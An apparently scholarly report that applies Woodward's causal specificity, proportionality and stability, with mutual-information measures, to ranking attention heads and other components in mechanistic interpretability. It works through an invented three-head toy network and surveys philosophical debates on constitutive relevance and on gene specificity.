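# Causal specificity, proportionality and stability as measures of how relevant a neural network component is

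## Components, circuits and the question of degree

Causal relationships have specificity, proportionality and stability to varying degrees. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, described all three properties with biology in mind. For example, a DNA sequence and the enzyme that transcribes it are both causes of an RNA molecule, but biologists tend to give the sequence a special place. Woodward wanted a vocabulary for such differences. Philosophers of biology have used measures from information theory to quantify these properties.

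A similar problem comes up in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers take some behaviour of a network, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, and look for the parts responsible for it. They usually sort the parts into those that belong to the responsible mechanism and those that do not. But their experiments show that some parts matter a great deal, others a little and many hardly at all. If researchers could measure Woodward's three properties for each part, they might be able to rank the parts by relevance and say in what respect one part matters more than another. No published study appears to have done this with all three properties for the parts of a real model.

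### Attention heads, features and circuits

A neural network turns numbers that encode an input into numbers that encode an output through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. Engineers call the intermediate numbers activations. Training sets the values by which the network multiplies, and no programmer chooses them, so the people who build a network can know its layout completely and still not know how it does a particular job.

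A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token, it outputs a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

Most current language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Setting aside a rescaling step, the final contents of the stream are the encoding of the input plus everything the layers added.

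An attention head is a unit in a transformer that moves information from some token positions to others. It works in three steps:

- At each position the head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
- It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions open to it. The closer the match, the more weight a position gets.
- It takes the sum of the values, weighted in this way, and adds the result to the stream at the position the query came from.

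Each layer has several attention heads in parallel, followed by a block of neurons that processes each position separately. In this report, "component" means any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on individually, such as a head, a neuron or a feature.

Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to study, so researchers began to look for patterns spread over many neurons. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a network's activations that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the concept in question and to make a causal difference to how the model handles that concept. They also warn that finding one relevant component does not show that it is the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that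 steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures in the same model may also affect refusal.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. The standard example is continuing a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C, because C followed B earlier. In a small transformer made up only of two layers of attention heads, two kinds of head produce this prediction together, and neither can do so alone. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. A head in the second layer, known as an induction head, then matches the final B to that information, gives the position of C a high weight and raises the logit of C.

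Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour a circuit must account for. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit's members "jointly contribute" to a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe circuits as groups of components that closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter, requiring a circuit to fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour on its own. Even these circuits are not unique, according to the same paper. The looser definitions already involve a matter of degree, since someone must decide how close the replication has to be.

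### How researchers test a component

Finding information in a network's activations is fairly easy, but showing that the network uses it is much harder. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To learn what a component does, researchers have to change it and observe the effects.

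On Woodward's interventionist account of causation, as Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. The relation is asymmetric, so intervening on Y does not change X. An intervention must also be surgical, meaning that it must affect Y only through X. Such interventions are rarely possible in brains, but in a neural network a researcher can overwrite one activation and leave everything else alone, which Saphra and Wiegreffe consider an advantage over studying the human brain.

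Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average or a random sample, then observes how the network's performance changes. Neuroscientists do something similar when they silence a group of cells.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" and on the same prompt with "Clara" in place of "Anna", storing the activations from both runs. The researcher then runs the model on the first prompt again, but gives one head the activation it had on the second. If "Clara" is now a more probable next word than "Anna", that head carried information about the name. If "Anna" is still more probable, either the head did not carry the name or something else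 made up for the change.

Both interventions produce a number. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the score of a component $S$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$s(S,x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If that difference is 3.0 in the normal run and 1.2 after the ablation of a head, the head scores 1.8. Researchers usually average such scores over a set of prompts that exercise the behaviour. "Effect-size score" will serve as the general name for a number of this sort, one that gives the change in an output measure under one chosen intervention on a component.

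The score does not quite match Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which requires holding every other variable fixed. In ablation and patching, the rest of the network responds to the change, so the score combines the component's direct effect on the output with its effects through later components, including any compensation by them.

### A yes-or-no test and a continuous reading

Circuit researchers are looking for a relation that philosophers of science call constitutive relevance. A thing or an activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it belongs to the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, as Craver, Glennan and Povich explain in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Carl Craver had earlier proposed a test, mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book on explanation in neuroscience. By this test, a part is relevant if intervening on it can change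 what the whole does and intervening on what the whole does can change the part. It is irrelevant if neither is possible.

The test applies to networks fairly easily. A researcher manipulates from the bottom up by ablating a head and observing the behaviour, and from the top down, roughly speaking, by giving the model a prompt that elicits the behaviour and observing the head. Whether the top-down half strictly makes sense is disputed. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that no one can intervene surgically on a whole, because every change in the whole comes with a change in some of its parts.

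Craver wanted the test to separate the constituents of a mechanism from everything else. One of his examples, which Baumgartner and Casini quote, is blood flow in the brain. Blood flow changes when people perform a cognitive task, but preventing the increase does not stop them from performing it. Read literally, the two conditions do not settle this case, because only one of the two manipulations has an effect. Craver still gives a yes-or-no answer and rules the blood flow out.

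Suppose a researcher ablates four heads in a network one at a time and gets effect-size scores of 1.80, 0.45, 0.06 and 0.01 (the figures are invented). A cut-off of 1.0 puts one head in the circuit, a cut-off of 0.1 puts in two, and a cut-off of 0.05 puts in three. If any change at all counts as manipulation, all four belong to the circuit, and so probably does nearly every other head in the model, because every head adds to the same residual stream and removing one will normally shift the logits at least slightly. Millière and Buckner report that many heads in trained language models look redundant, but the finding behind this is that researchers can switch them off "without much observable effect", which leaves room for a small effect.

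Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off, and they do so openly. One widely used method, Automatic Circuit Discovery, discards any connection that scores below a preset threshold, and Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to that threshold among its weaknesses. Researchers still face a choice when they test the finished circuit as a whole. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and the network itself does not determine whether 60% is enough.

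Every science ignores tiny effects, and neuroscientists do not worry about this, as a defender of the yes-or-no view might point out. But in a laboratory, measurement noise largely sets the cut-off, because an effect too small to detect counts as no effect. Measurements on networks have far less noise. A researcher who repeats the same run with the same replacement gets the same number, apart from rounding, so a score of 0.01 may be a real effect. Averages do vary with the sample of prompts, but the researcher can reduce that uncertainty by running more prompts.

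Ranking components by their effect-size scores, without a cut-off, keeps more information but still reduces each component to one number. A head that scores 2.0 on every twentieth prompt and 0 on the rest has the same average, 0.1, as a head that scores 0.1 on every prompt. Someone who wants to understand or change the network would treat the two very differently.

### Specificity, proportionality and stability

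Woodward's three properties are candidates for what the single number leaves out.

- Specificity is, in one sense, how finely the states of a cause control the states of its effect (range of influence) and, in another, how nearly each state of the cause pairs with exactly one state of the effect (one-to-one specificity).
- Proportionality is how well the description of a cause contains the detail that matters to the effect and no more.
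- Stability is how far a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change, that is, when the prompt, the other components or anything else around the cause and its effect is different.

"Specificity" and "stability" mean something else in much of the interpretability literature. Papers there often use "specificity" for how far a component affects one behaviour without affecting others, which this report calls task selectivity. Barez and colleagues include "stability" among their standards for good interpretability work, meaning mainly that a finding should hold under a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrase of the prompt. Woodward's stability is a property of the causal relationship itself, and only the paraphrase test comes close to measuring it.

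### Entropy and mutual information

Philosophers of biology have proposed measures of these properties based on a few definitions from information theory. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable $X$ before one learns its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair die with eight sides has an entropy of 3 bits, because $\log_2 8 = 3$.

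Entropy is lower when the outcomes are not equally likely. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, because its result is easier to guess.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once one knows another variable $Y$:

$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,H(X \mid Y = y).$$

If a truthful witness reports whether the die shows an odd or an even number, four possibilities remain either way, and the conditional entropy is 2 bits.

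Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

For the die and the witness it comes to 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Mutual information measures an average reduction in uncertainty, so a variable that is occasionally decisive can have low mutual information with the thing it decides. Suppose the witness reports only whether the die shows an eight. One time in eight the answer is yes, which removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. Seven times in eight the answer is no, and seven possibilities remain, which leaves about 2.81 bits. The conditional entropy is then 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.54 bits.

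Mutual information is also symmetric. The number on the die gives as much information about the witness's report as the report gives about the number, 1 bit in the odd-or-even case, even though the die causes the report and not the reverse. Barez and colleagues accordingly note that such quantities do not directly establish causal mechanisms. To turn mutual information into a causal measure, one has to take the probabilities from interventions, which means setting $X$ from outside, letting $Y$ respond, and computing the information between the values set for $X$ and the resulting values of $Y$.

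### The toy network

Real attention heads have activations made of dozens of numbers or more, too many for anyone to work out their entropies on paper. The toy network is invented and has only three heads, so a reader can check every figure by hand. Its task is a much simplified version of indirect object identification, a task researchers have studied in real language models, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the right person.

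The output is always one of five words: Anna, Ben, Clara, David or "the". The heads are as follows.

- The copying head, A, carries one of the four names. All four are equally likely.
- The gate head, G, is either on or off. When it is on, it lets a name through to the output. When it is off, the output is "the", as suits a sentence that should continue with "the teacher" and not with a name. G is on for 90% of prompts, whichever name the prompt calls for.
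- The backup head, B, carries the same name as A. It reaches the output only when A is silent.

In normal operation neither A nor B is ever silent, so silence is always the work of a researcher who has ablated a head. Both take the name from the prompt, and B does not take it from A. An intervention on A therefore leaves B as it was. The complete rule for the output fits in four lines:

| Gate head G | Copying head A | Backup head B | Output |
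|---|---|---|---|
| on | carries a name | in any state | the name in A |
| on | silent | carries a name | the name in B |
| on | silent | silent | "the" |
| off | in any state | in any state | "the" |

If nobody intervenes, each name appears on 22.5% of prompts and "the" on the remaining 10%.

When the gate is on and the name in the prompt is Anna, patching A with its activation from a Clara prompt changes the output to "Clara", because the output follows A whenever A carries a name, even if B still carries "Anna". Ablating A alone leaves the output as "Anna", because B takes over. Ablating B alone also leaves it unchanged, and only ablating both changes it to "the". Similarly, either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own, so removing one does not affect that function, but Craver and his co-authors, whom Baumgartner and Casini quote, still count both kidneys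 as relevant.

Every calculation on the toy network is simpler because its heads have only a few distinct states: four names and silence for A and B, on and off for G. A real head's activations vary continuously, so before computing an entropy, a researcher would have to decide which activations count as the same state or estimate a continuous distribution from samples. Different decisions can give different numbers of bits for the same head.

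## How causal measures can bear on membership in a mechanism

Most philosophers of mechanism deny that belonging to a mechanism is a causal relationship. This is an obstacle to using Woodward's three properties to rank the parts of a circuit:

1. Specificity, proportionality and stability are respects in which relationships between causes and effects differ by degree.
2. Constitutive relevance relates a part of a mechanism to what the whole mechanism does.
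3. A part does not cause what the whole does.
4. Therefore, a measure of any of the three properties grades some relation other than constitutive relevance.

The usual defence of the third premise comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a cause and its effect must be distinct, non-overlapping events. For example, saying a whole sentence does not cause you to say its first half. Craver, Glennan and Povich apply this to a neuron's electrical pulse. The pulse includes its rising phase, so if the rising phase caused the pulse, it would have to cause itself.

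Some philosophers reject the premise. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, cites Bert Leuridan, who accepts that constitutive relevance is a special kind of causal relevance. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, doubts that Lewis's principle applies, because the parts of a mechanism are not parts in Lewis's sense. Unbonded atoms, for example, make a sum of atoms but not a molecule. If the premise is false, the obstacle disappears. Kistler and Krickel both still treat constitution as non-causal, but causal measures can bear on membership even if it is.

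### Mutual manipulability and its critics

Craver's 2007 test, mutual manipulability, involves intervening on both the part and the whole. Its exact form also requires that the part belong to the whole and that both interventions be surgical. Passing the test is enough to establish that the part is relevant.

Baumgartner and Casini, and earlier Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, argue that no intervention on the whole can be surgical. Suppose someone intervenes on what the whole does and the part changes. Wholes and their parts do not cause each other, so neither change caused the other. The intervention must therefore have caused both changes separately, which means it was not surgical.

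Gualtiero Piccinini replied in a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection. In the discussion under the post, he compares the case to pushing a shopping cart. One push moves the cart and the groceries in it, and it would be odd to say that the push reached them by two causal routes. Krickel answered that the number of routes is not very important, because the objection needs only that the intervention must change two variables at once when neither causes the other. This seems right, since if every push moves both the cart and the groceries, pushing cannot show that the groceries moved because the cart did.

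Piccinini also suggested that, in practice, scientists manipulate the input to the whole and then observe the part. This reply does not refute that suggestion, and the 2021 version of Craver's account develops the same idea.

### A component between input and output

Craver and colleagues now describe what a mechanism does as a process with an input and an output. For example, a certain roundworm backs away when someone taps its head. The tap is the input, the backward movement is the output, and the neurons and muscles lie in between. A "top-down" experiment is then an ordinary intervention on the input, and a "bottom-up" experiment is an ordinary intervention on something in the middle. Neither requires causation between a whole and its parts.

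They propose four conditions, which they call matched interlevel experiments. Together the conditions are sufficient to establish that a part is constitutively relevant:

- **Inhibition:** if a researcher provides the input and prevents the part from acting, the output changes or fails to occur.
- **Excitation:** if a researcher stimulates the part, the output occurs.
- **Activation:** if a researcher provides the input and the output occurs, the part is active too.
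- **Matching:** the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and within an overlapping range.

Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of that neuron can kill it. But brushing the worm cannot kill the neuron, so the two results do not show that the firing lies on a route from brushing to cell death. The matching condition rules out this inference. For networks, the condition favours patching with activations from real prompts. Multiplying a head's activation by twenty may well change the output, but this is weak evidence about what the head does on prompts that never produce such a value.

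The conditions are about evidence for constitutive relevance. Craver and colleagues say that constitutive relevance itself is causal betweenness, meaning that the part lies causally between the input and the output. They also call it a kind of causal mediation, in which the input affects the output "partly or wholly via" the part.

If this is right, the second premise of the obstacle no longer supports its conclusion, because the relation between part and whole consists of causal relations. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, describes the new account as a reduction of constitutive relations to causal mediation, but she does not think this undermines mechanistic explanation. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, made a similar argument about earlier accounts of this type. He concluded that they leave no distinctive form of explanation across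 levels, but that intermediate causes still have explanatory value because studying them reveals the conditions under which the input will keep producing the output.

The four conditions are sufficient for membership but not necessary. In the toy network, the gate head G passes all four. Turning it off on an Anna prompt changes the output to "the", turning it on where it would be off produces a name, and ordinary prompts produce both states. The copying head A supplies the name on every prompt that requires one, but it fails the inhibition test because B takes over when A is off. As long as A carries a name, B fails both inhibition and excitation. So the conditions establish that G is a member but leave open whether A and B are.

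### Objections to causal betweenness

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new account loses what made the old one valuable. It no longer distinguishes constitution from causation, and it cannot separate members from non-members. Because it gives only a sufficient condition for membership, it cannot rule anything out, including the blood flow. They add that "causally between" could mean any of three things.

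Membership in a mechanism could mean that the part is on a causal path from input to output. In that case the conditions are stricter than necessary, because activation together with either inhibition or excitation is enough to establish a path without matching. This reading would at least count head A as a member, since it meets the activation and excitation conditions.

Membership in a mechanism could mean that influence actually passes from the input through the part to the output. A causal path through the part does not guarantee this. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Testosterone below some threshold causes hair growth, so there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth. But if the drug cannot lower testosterone that far, taking it does not affect hair growth.

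They also construct a case that satisfies all four conditions even though no influence passes through the part. A network version would have a head and three prompt formats. In the first two formats, the head's activation is the same whatever name the prompt contains, but changing the head changes the output. In the third, the head's activation follows the name, but the output gets the name by another route and does not depend on the head. The inhibition experiment succeeds in the first format, excitation in the second and activation in the third, and the values match, but in no format does the name affect the output through the head. To detect this, a researcher has to stay within one format, block the other route and check whether changing the name still changes the output.

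Finally, "causally between" could include things that affect the process without responding to the input. Craver and colleagues seem to want this reading because of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed part of the frame in which the pedal spindle turns. Pedalling cannot move the bicycle without the bracket, but it does not change the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something the input does not affect is not causally between input and output. If standing conditions count anyway, so do gravity, mild temperatures and oxygen. One could count only conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but the 2021 account dropped the requirement that a component be part of something larger.

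Kistler raises a different objection, about levels. The worm's neurons lie between the tap and the movement, but each neuron is also a mechanism with an input and an output, so on this account it is just a chain of smaller activities. Each of those is a chain of still smaller ones, down to activities that have no parts. The whole mechanism is then one long chain at the bottom level, and "neuron" and "worm" are labels for stretches of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and thinks it conflicts with scientific practice, since biologists manipulate and measure neurons and whole worms as well as the smallest parts. He also notes that there may be no bottom level, and that causation may not apply in fundamental physics.

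The last two points are less of a problem for a neural network. Considered as a program, it has a bottom level, the individual multiplications and additions, and a researcher can intervene on any of them. The main complaint still applies, because researchers ablate and patch whole attention heads and want their results to be about heads.

Aizawa answers Kistler in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*. He points out that a conflict with scientific practice counts against the four conditions if they describe how scientists work, but is irrelevant if they are only a coherent set of sufficient conditions. He also considers replies that Craver and colleagues could make, for example that they write explicitly about higher and lower levels. But he concludes that Kistler's main point stands for mechanisms that belong to a definite thing such as a worm.

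Aizawa himself thinks scientists often establish constitution by inferring what would explain their results, without experiments across levels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane fixed while they changed the surrounding solution. The early current flowed inward when the solution contained sodium, outward when the sodium was removed, and inward again when it was restored. They inferred that sodium ions were moving through the membrane, although they could not measure the movement directly. Interpretability researchers rarely face that difficulty, because they can read every activation.

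Kistler's alternative is to keep the experiments but interpret them more modestly. An experiment directly shows only causal relations, and these can hold between variables at different levels, such as a tap on the worm and the firing of one neuron. A scientist first works out the causes and effects of each candidate part. Then, if the part is inside the whole and acts at the right time, the scientist adds a constitution relation to the model as a further hypothesis.

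Krickel reaches a similar view, but she keeps constitutive relevance non-causal and says that manipulability is causal. On her account, a part interacts with temporal parts of what the mechanism does, though not with the whole of it. An early stage of the worm's response causes the neuron to fire, and the firing causes a later stage. In the discussion under Piccinini's post, she concedes that this may not fit cases in which part and whole change at the same moment, such as a turning wheel and a moving car. Her account fits a transformer fairly well, because the layers operate in sequence.

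Craver and colleagues, Kistler, and Krickel disagree about what constitution is, but on all three accounts the evidence for it includes one causal relation in which the part is the effect and another in which it is the cause. We can use Woodward's properties of specificity, proportionality and stability to grade both relations.

### Two relations for each head

A head lies between the prompt and the output. The first relation is how far the head's activation depends on the prompt, and the second is how far the output depends on the head's activation. Suppose the behaviour is "supply the right name" and the researcher uses only prompts that call for one. The toy network then gives these results:

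| Head | Effect on the head of changing the name in the prompt | Effect on the output of changing the head alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head A | A carries the new name | the output follows A |
| Backup head B | B carries the new name | none, as long as A carries a name |
| Gate head G | none, G stays on | turning G off produces "the" |

Only A is strong on both relations. B carries the information, but the output does not normally depend on it. Such a head could be a backup, or it could be unrelated to the behaviour, like the blood flow in Craver's example. G is like the bicycle's bracket. The model cannot output a name without it, but it does not affect which name is chosen. G passes the activation test in an interesting way only if some prompts call for "the", because then it responds to the input. Otherwise it is a standing condition. Craver and colleagues would accept this dependence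 on the prompts, since they hold that a mechanism is always for a particular behaviour.

Circuit research has paid more attention to the second relation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that researchers often require that ablating each node of a circuit affect the output. A head like G easily passes this test, and so might a head that is necessary for every task.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used two automated methods to find a separate circuit for each example of a task. A large fraction of each circuit came from the same set of components, and ablating this set reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, so by the usual standard these components matter. But ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. This shows that a large effect on the output is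 poor evidence that a component belongs to a particular task's mechanism. Because the paper ablated whole sets, the result does not show which single components are like G, and a component can belong to several mechanisms.

High scores on both relations are not quite enough either. Suppose a head has four equally common states, which encode two independent facts: whether the name in the prompt is Anna or Ben, and whether the prompt is in the past or present tense. Suppose also that the output depends only on the tense. The name and the head share 1 bit of information, and so do the head and the output, but no information about the name reaches the output. If the head is the only route and the researcher measures both relations on the same prompts, the smaller score is an upper limit on how much information about the name can reach the output. To find out how much does, the researcher has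 to change the name and follow the change all the way to the output.

### Degree of membership or degree of importance

Suppose a researcher finds that much of the prompt's effect on the output runs through one attention head and very little through another. The first head might be a member of the mechanism to a higher degree, just as the market square is more a part of a town than the last scattered houses on the road out. Or both heads might be full members of unequal importance, just as someone who owns 60% of a company has more power than someone who owns 1%, although both are equally shareholders.

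Craver and colleagues do not say that a part which mediates less of an effect is less of a component, though the phrase "partly or wholly via" suggests that membership has degrees. If constitutive relevance is causal mediation, and a part can mediate more or less of an effect, then perhaps it can be more or less relevant. But a part that mediates little may still be fully a component, just as a country lane that carries 2% of the traffic between two cities lies between them as fully as the motorway does.

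A better argument for degrees of membership is that nearly every head in a transformer affects the output at least slightly. If membership is all or nothing and no cut-off applies, then nearly every head is a member, and we learn very little by calling a head one. Degrees of membership would let us distinguish between heads in a useful way again.

Another argument starts from the scope of Craver and colleagues' account, which they developed for particular events, leaving types of mechanism for later work. A circuit is supposed to explain a task, which covers many prompts, and a component might lie between input and output on only some of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only a small fraction of each example's circuit. It would be natural to say that a neuron that belongs to the mechanism on 80% of prompts is more a part of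 it than one that belongs on 5%. One could also say that each neuron is a full member on that share of prompts, but for a mechanism that covers a whole task, the two descriptions may differ only in wording. These percentages measure how often a neuron belongs, and a neuron could belong on every prompt while contributing very little each time.

The existing definitions do not allow degrees of membership. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph, and a node is either in a subgraph or not. Baumgartner and Casini's theory of constitution is also all or nothing. They consider sets of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes something in the set, no matter how many further causes are taken into account. A part is a constituent if it belongs to such a set and the set would lose this property if anything were removed from it. By this definition, both kidneys are constituents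 of the regulation of blood plasma, though they may belong to different sets, and the bicycle's bracket is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement.

Definitions can change, so the backup head is a more informative case. If a researcher holds A at "Anna" and changes the name in the prompt to Clara, none of the effect reaches the output through B, but all of it does if the researcher silences A before making the same change. B itself is the same in both cases. It would be strange to say that B joined the mechanism only when the researcher silenced A, just as it would be to say that your second kidney joins the mechanism that filters your blood only when a surgeon removes the first.

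A degree of causal influence does not imply a degree of membership. A component can be a member and have no influence under present conditions, and its influence can change while its membership stays the same. The measures can grade how important a component is under stated conditions, once there is some reason to think that it lies between the prompt and the output. The difference matters in practice because someone who wants to stop the toy network from producing names, and who takes B's score of zero to mean that B is not a member, will ablate only A, and the network will still produce names.

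## Causal specificity as range of influence

Two causes can be equally necessary for an effect and still control it to very different extents. A radio plays music only if someone has switched it on and tuned it. The switch determines whether there is any sound, and the dial determines which of many programmes comes out. Woodward uses this contrast to explain specificity as range of influence. In the toy network, the copying head A acts like the dial and the gate head G acts like the switch.

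### From Lewis's influence to Woodward's specificity

Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2009) connects specificity with what David Lewis called influence. Lewis introduced influence in *Causation as Influence* (2000) to repair his theory of causation, which relied on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. That idea fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, but without it Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

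Lewis's solution was to consider small changes to the throw as well as its absence. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier or harder, the bottle would have shattered slightly earlier or in a different way. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made no such difference. By Lewis's definition, an event C influences an event E if there is a substantial range of alterations of C (C₁, C₂ and so on), none too distant from what actually happened, and a matching range of alterations of E (E₁, E₂ and so on), at least some of which differ from each other. The ranges match if E₁ would have occurred had C₁ occurred, E₂ would have occurred had C₂ occurred, and so on.

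The copying head corresponds to Suzy and the backup head B to Billy. Silencing the copying head is a distant alteration, while making it output another name is a near one, so a researcher who only ablates the head will miss its influence.

Lewis wanted influence to define causation. Woodward uses it to distinguish between causes, since a switch is as much a cause as a dial. He also changes the definition in two ways, as Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, points out. He replaces events with variables, and he drops the requirement that the alterations be near. For Woodward, a cause with several possible states has influence over an effect if, for the most part:

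- each state of the cause reliably leads to one state of the effect;
- few states of the cause lead to the same state of the effect;
- every state of the effect results from some state of the cause.

The pattern has to hold under interventions, and when and where the effect occurs should depend on the cause in a similar way. Weber adds that relationships can fit this description to different degrees, because they can link more or fewer states and be closer to or further from a perfect pairing.

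### DNA and the rest of the cell

Philosophers of biology took up causal specificity because of a debate about genes. Biologists often say that DNA contains the information for a protein, while the rest of the cell only reads it. Defenders of the causal parity thesis object that a protein also depends on enzymes, transfer RNAs and much else, and they see no good reason to single out DNA.

Ken Waters replied in 2007 that only some causes account for the differences that actually exist in a population. He calls these causes actual difference makers. For example, a bacterium makes thousands of different proteins with the same machinery, and the proteins differ because the DNA sequences and the messenger RNAs copied from them differ.

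In animals, plants and fungi, both DNA and splicing account for actual differences between proteins. In splicing, a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins up the rest. By keeping different pieces, it can make several messenger RNAs from one gene. Waters therefore added that DNA is the more specific cause, because changes in its sequence could produce far more proteins than splicing could.

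Weber objects that DNA and RNA seem to have the same role even where their sequences do not vary. Reticulocytes, which are immature red blood cells, make only haemoglobin. In an experiment on the genetic code, Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg gave a cell extract an artificial RNA made of a single repeated base. The sequence did not vary in either case, so it was not an actual difference maker, but biologists describe the RNA's role there in the same terms as anywhere else.

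Relying on specificity alone causes the opposite problem. A transfer RNA brings an amino acid, the building block of a protein, to a particular three-letter sequence in the messenger RNA. If someone kept the messenger RNA fixed and swapped the transfer RNAs, after every step if necessary, they could build any protein of that length. Cells don't do this, but it is physically possible. So transfer RNA is about as specific a cause of the protein as DNA is, by Woodward's definition.

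### Mutual information between interventions and effects

Waters and Woodward left specificity without a number. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, supplied one. They measure the specificity of a cause C for an effect E by the mutual information between the values that interventions give to C and the resulting values of E:

$$I(\hat C;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid \hat C).$$

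The hat means that someone sets C from outside. Written out in full, the measure is

$$I(\hat C;E)=\sum_c p(c)\sum_e p(e\mid \hat c)\,\log_2\frac{p(e\mid \hat c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,p(e\mid \hat c')}.$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of setting C to the value $c$, and $p(e\mid\hat c)$ is the probability of the effect $e$ after that intervention. The denominator is the probability of $e$ averaged over all the interventions. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had already proposed an expression of the same form, called "information flow". Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

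The hat, which marks values set by intervention, makes a large difference for the backup head, B. In ordinary runs with the gate on 90% of the time, B shares 1.8 bits of information with the output because it carries the same name as A. If a researcher sets B to a random name, this has no effect on the output, so the measure is zero.

Both entropies in the formula have to come from the same set of interventions. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) show that a related quantity, which starts from the entropy of the effect before any intervention, can be negative. Suppose the gate is on for only 10% of prompts. The output is then nearly always "the", and its entropy is only 0.67 bits. If a researcher turns the gate on in half of all runs, the output has 2 bits of entropy when the gate is on and none when it is off, which averages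 to 1 bit. The gain is therefore 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 bits. The measure of Griffiths and colleagues gives 1 bit in the same experiment, because the researcher's switching raises the entropy of the output to 2 bits.

Mutual information covers only part of Woodward's description. It increases with the number of effects a cause can reliably select, but it does not fall when several states of the cause have the same effect, as when many different messenger RNAs lead to the same protein. Another measure, variation of information, does account for such duplication.

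In *Comparing Causes* (2017), Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz claim that a variable is a cause in the interventionist sense if and only if its specificity is non-zero. This follows from the formula. If no intervention on C changes the probabilities of E, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. If two interventions that each have some chance of occurring lead to different probabilities of E, the total is above zero.

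That proviso is important because a cause that never varies scores zero, no matter how much varying it would change the effect. Background conditions can also hide a cause, as A hides B. The equivalence therefore holds only if we consider every relevant setting of the cause and the background conditions. Nearly every head in a transformer has some effect on the output, so the size of the score is more useful than whether it is zero.

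### What the measure gives for genes

Griffiths and colleagues tried their measure on a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017), goes through three of their comparisons between DNA and splicing. The calculations treat all the genes in a population as equally probable, and likewise all the splice variants. If each state of a cause also yields a different product, the cause's specificity is the base-2 logarithm of its number of states.

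| Case | Genes | Splice variants per gene | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSCAM, a gene in fruit-fly neurons | 1 | 38,016 | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| The two human relatives of DSCAM | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules | about 100 | about 150 | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

DNA scores zero in the first row because all the neurons have the same gene. In the last row, 100 genes with 150 variants each give 15,000 possible products, or 13.9 bits of uncertainty, and DNA and splicing each account for about half of it. These figures do not support the idea that DNA is the more specific cause.

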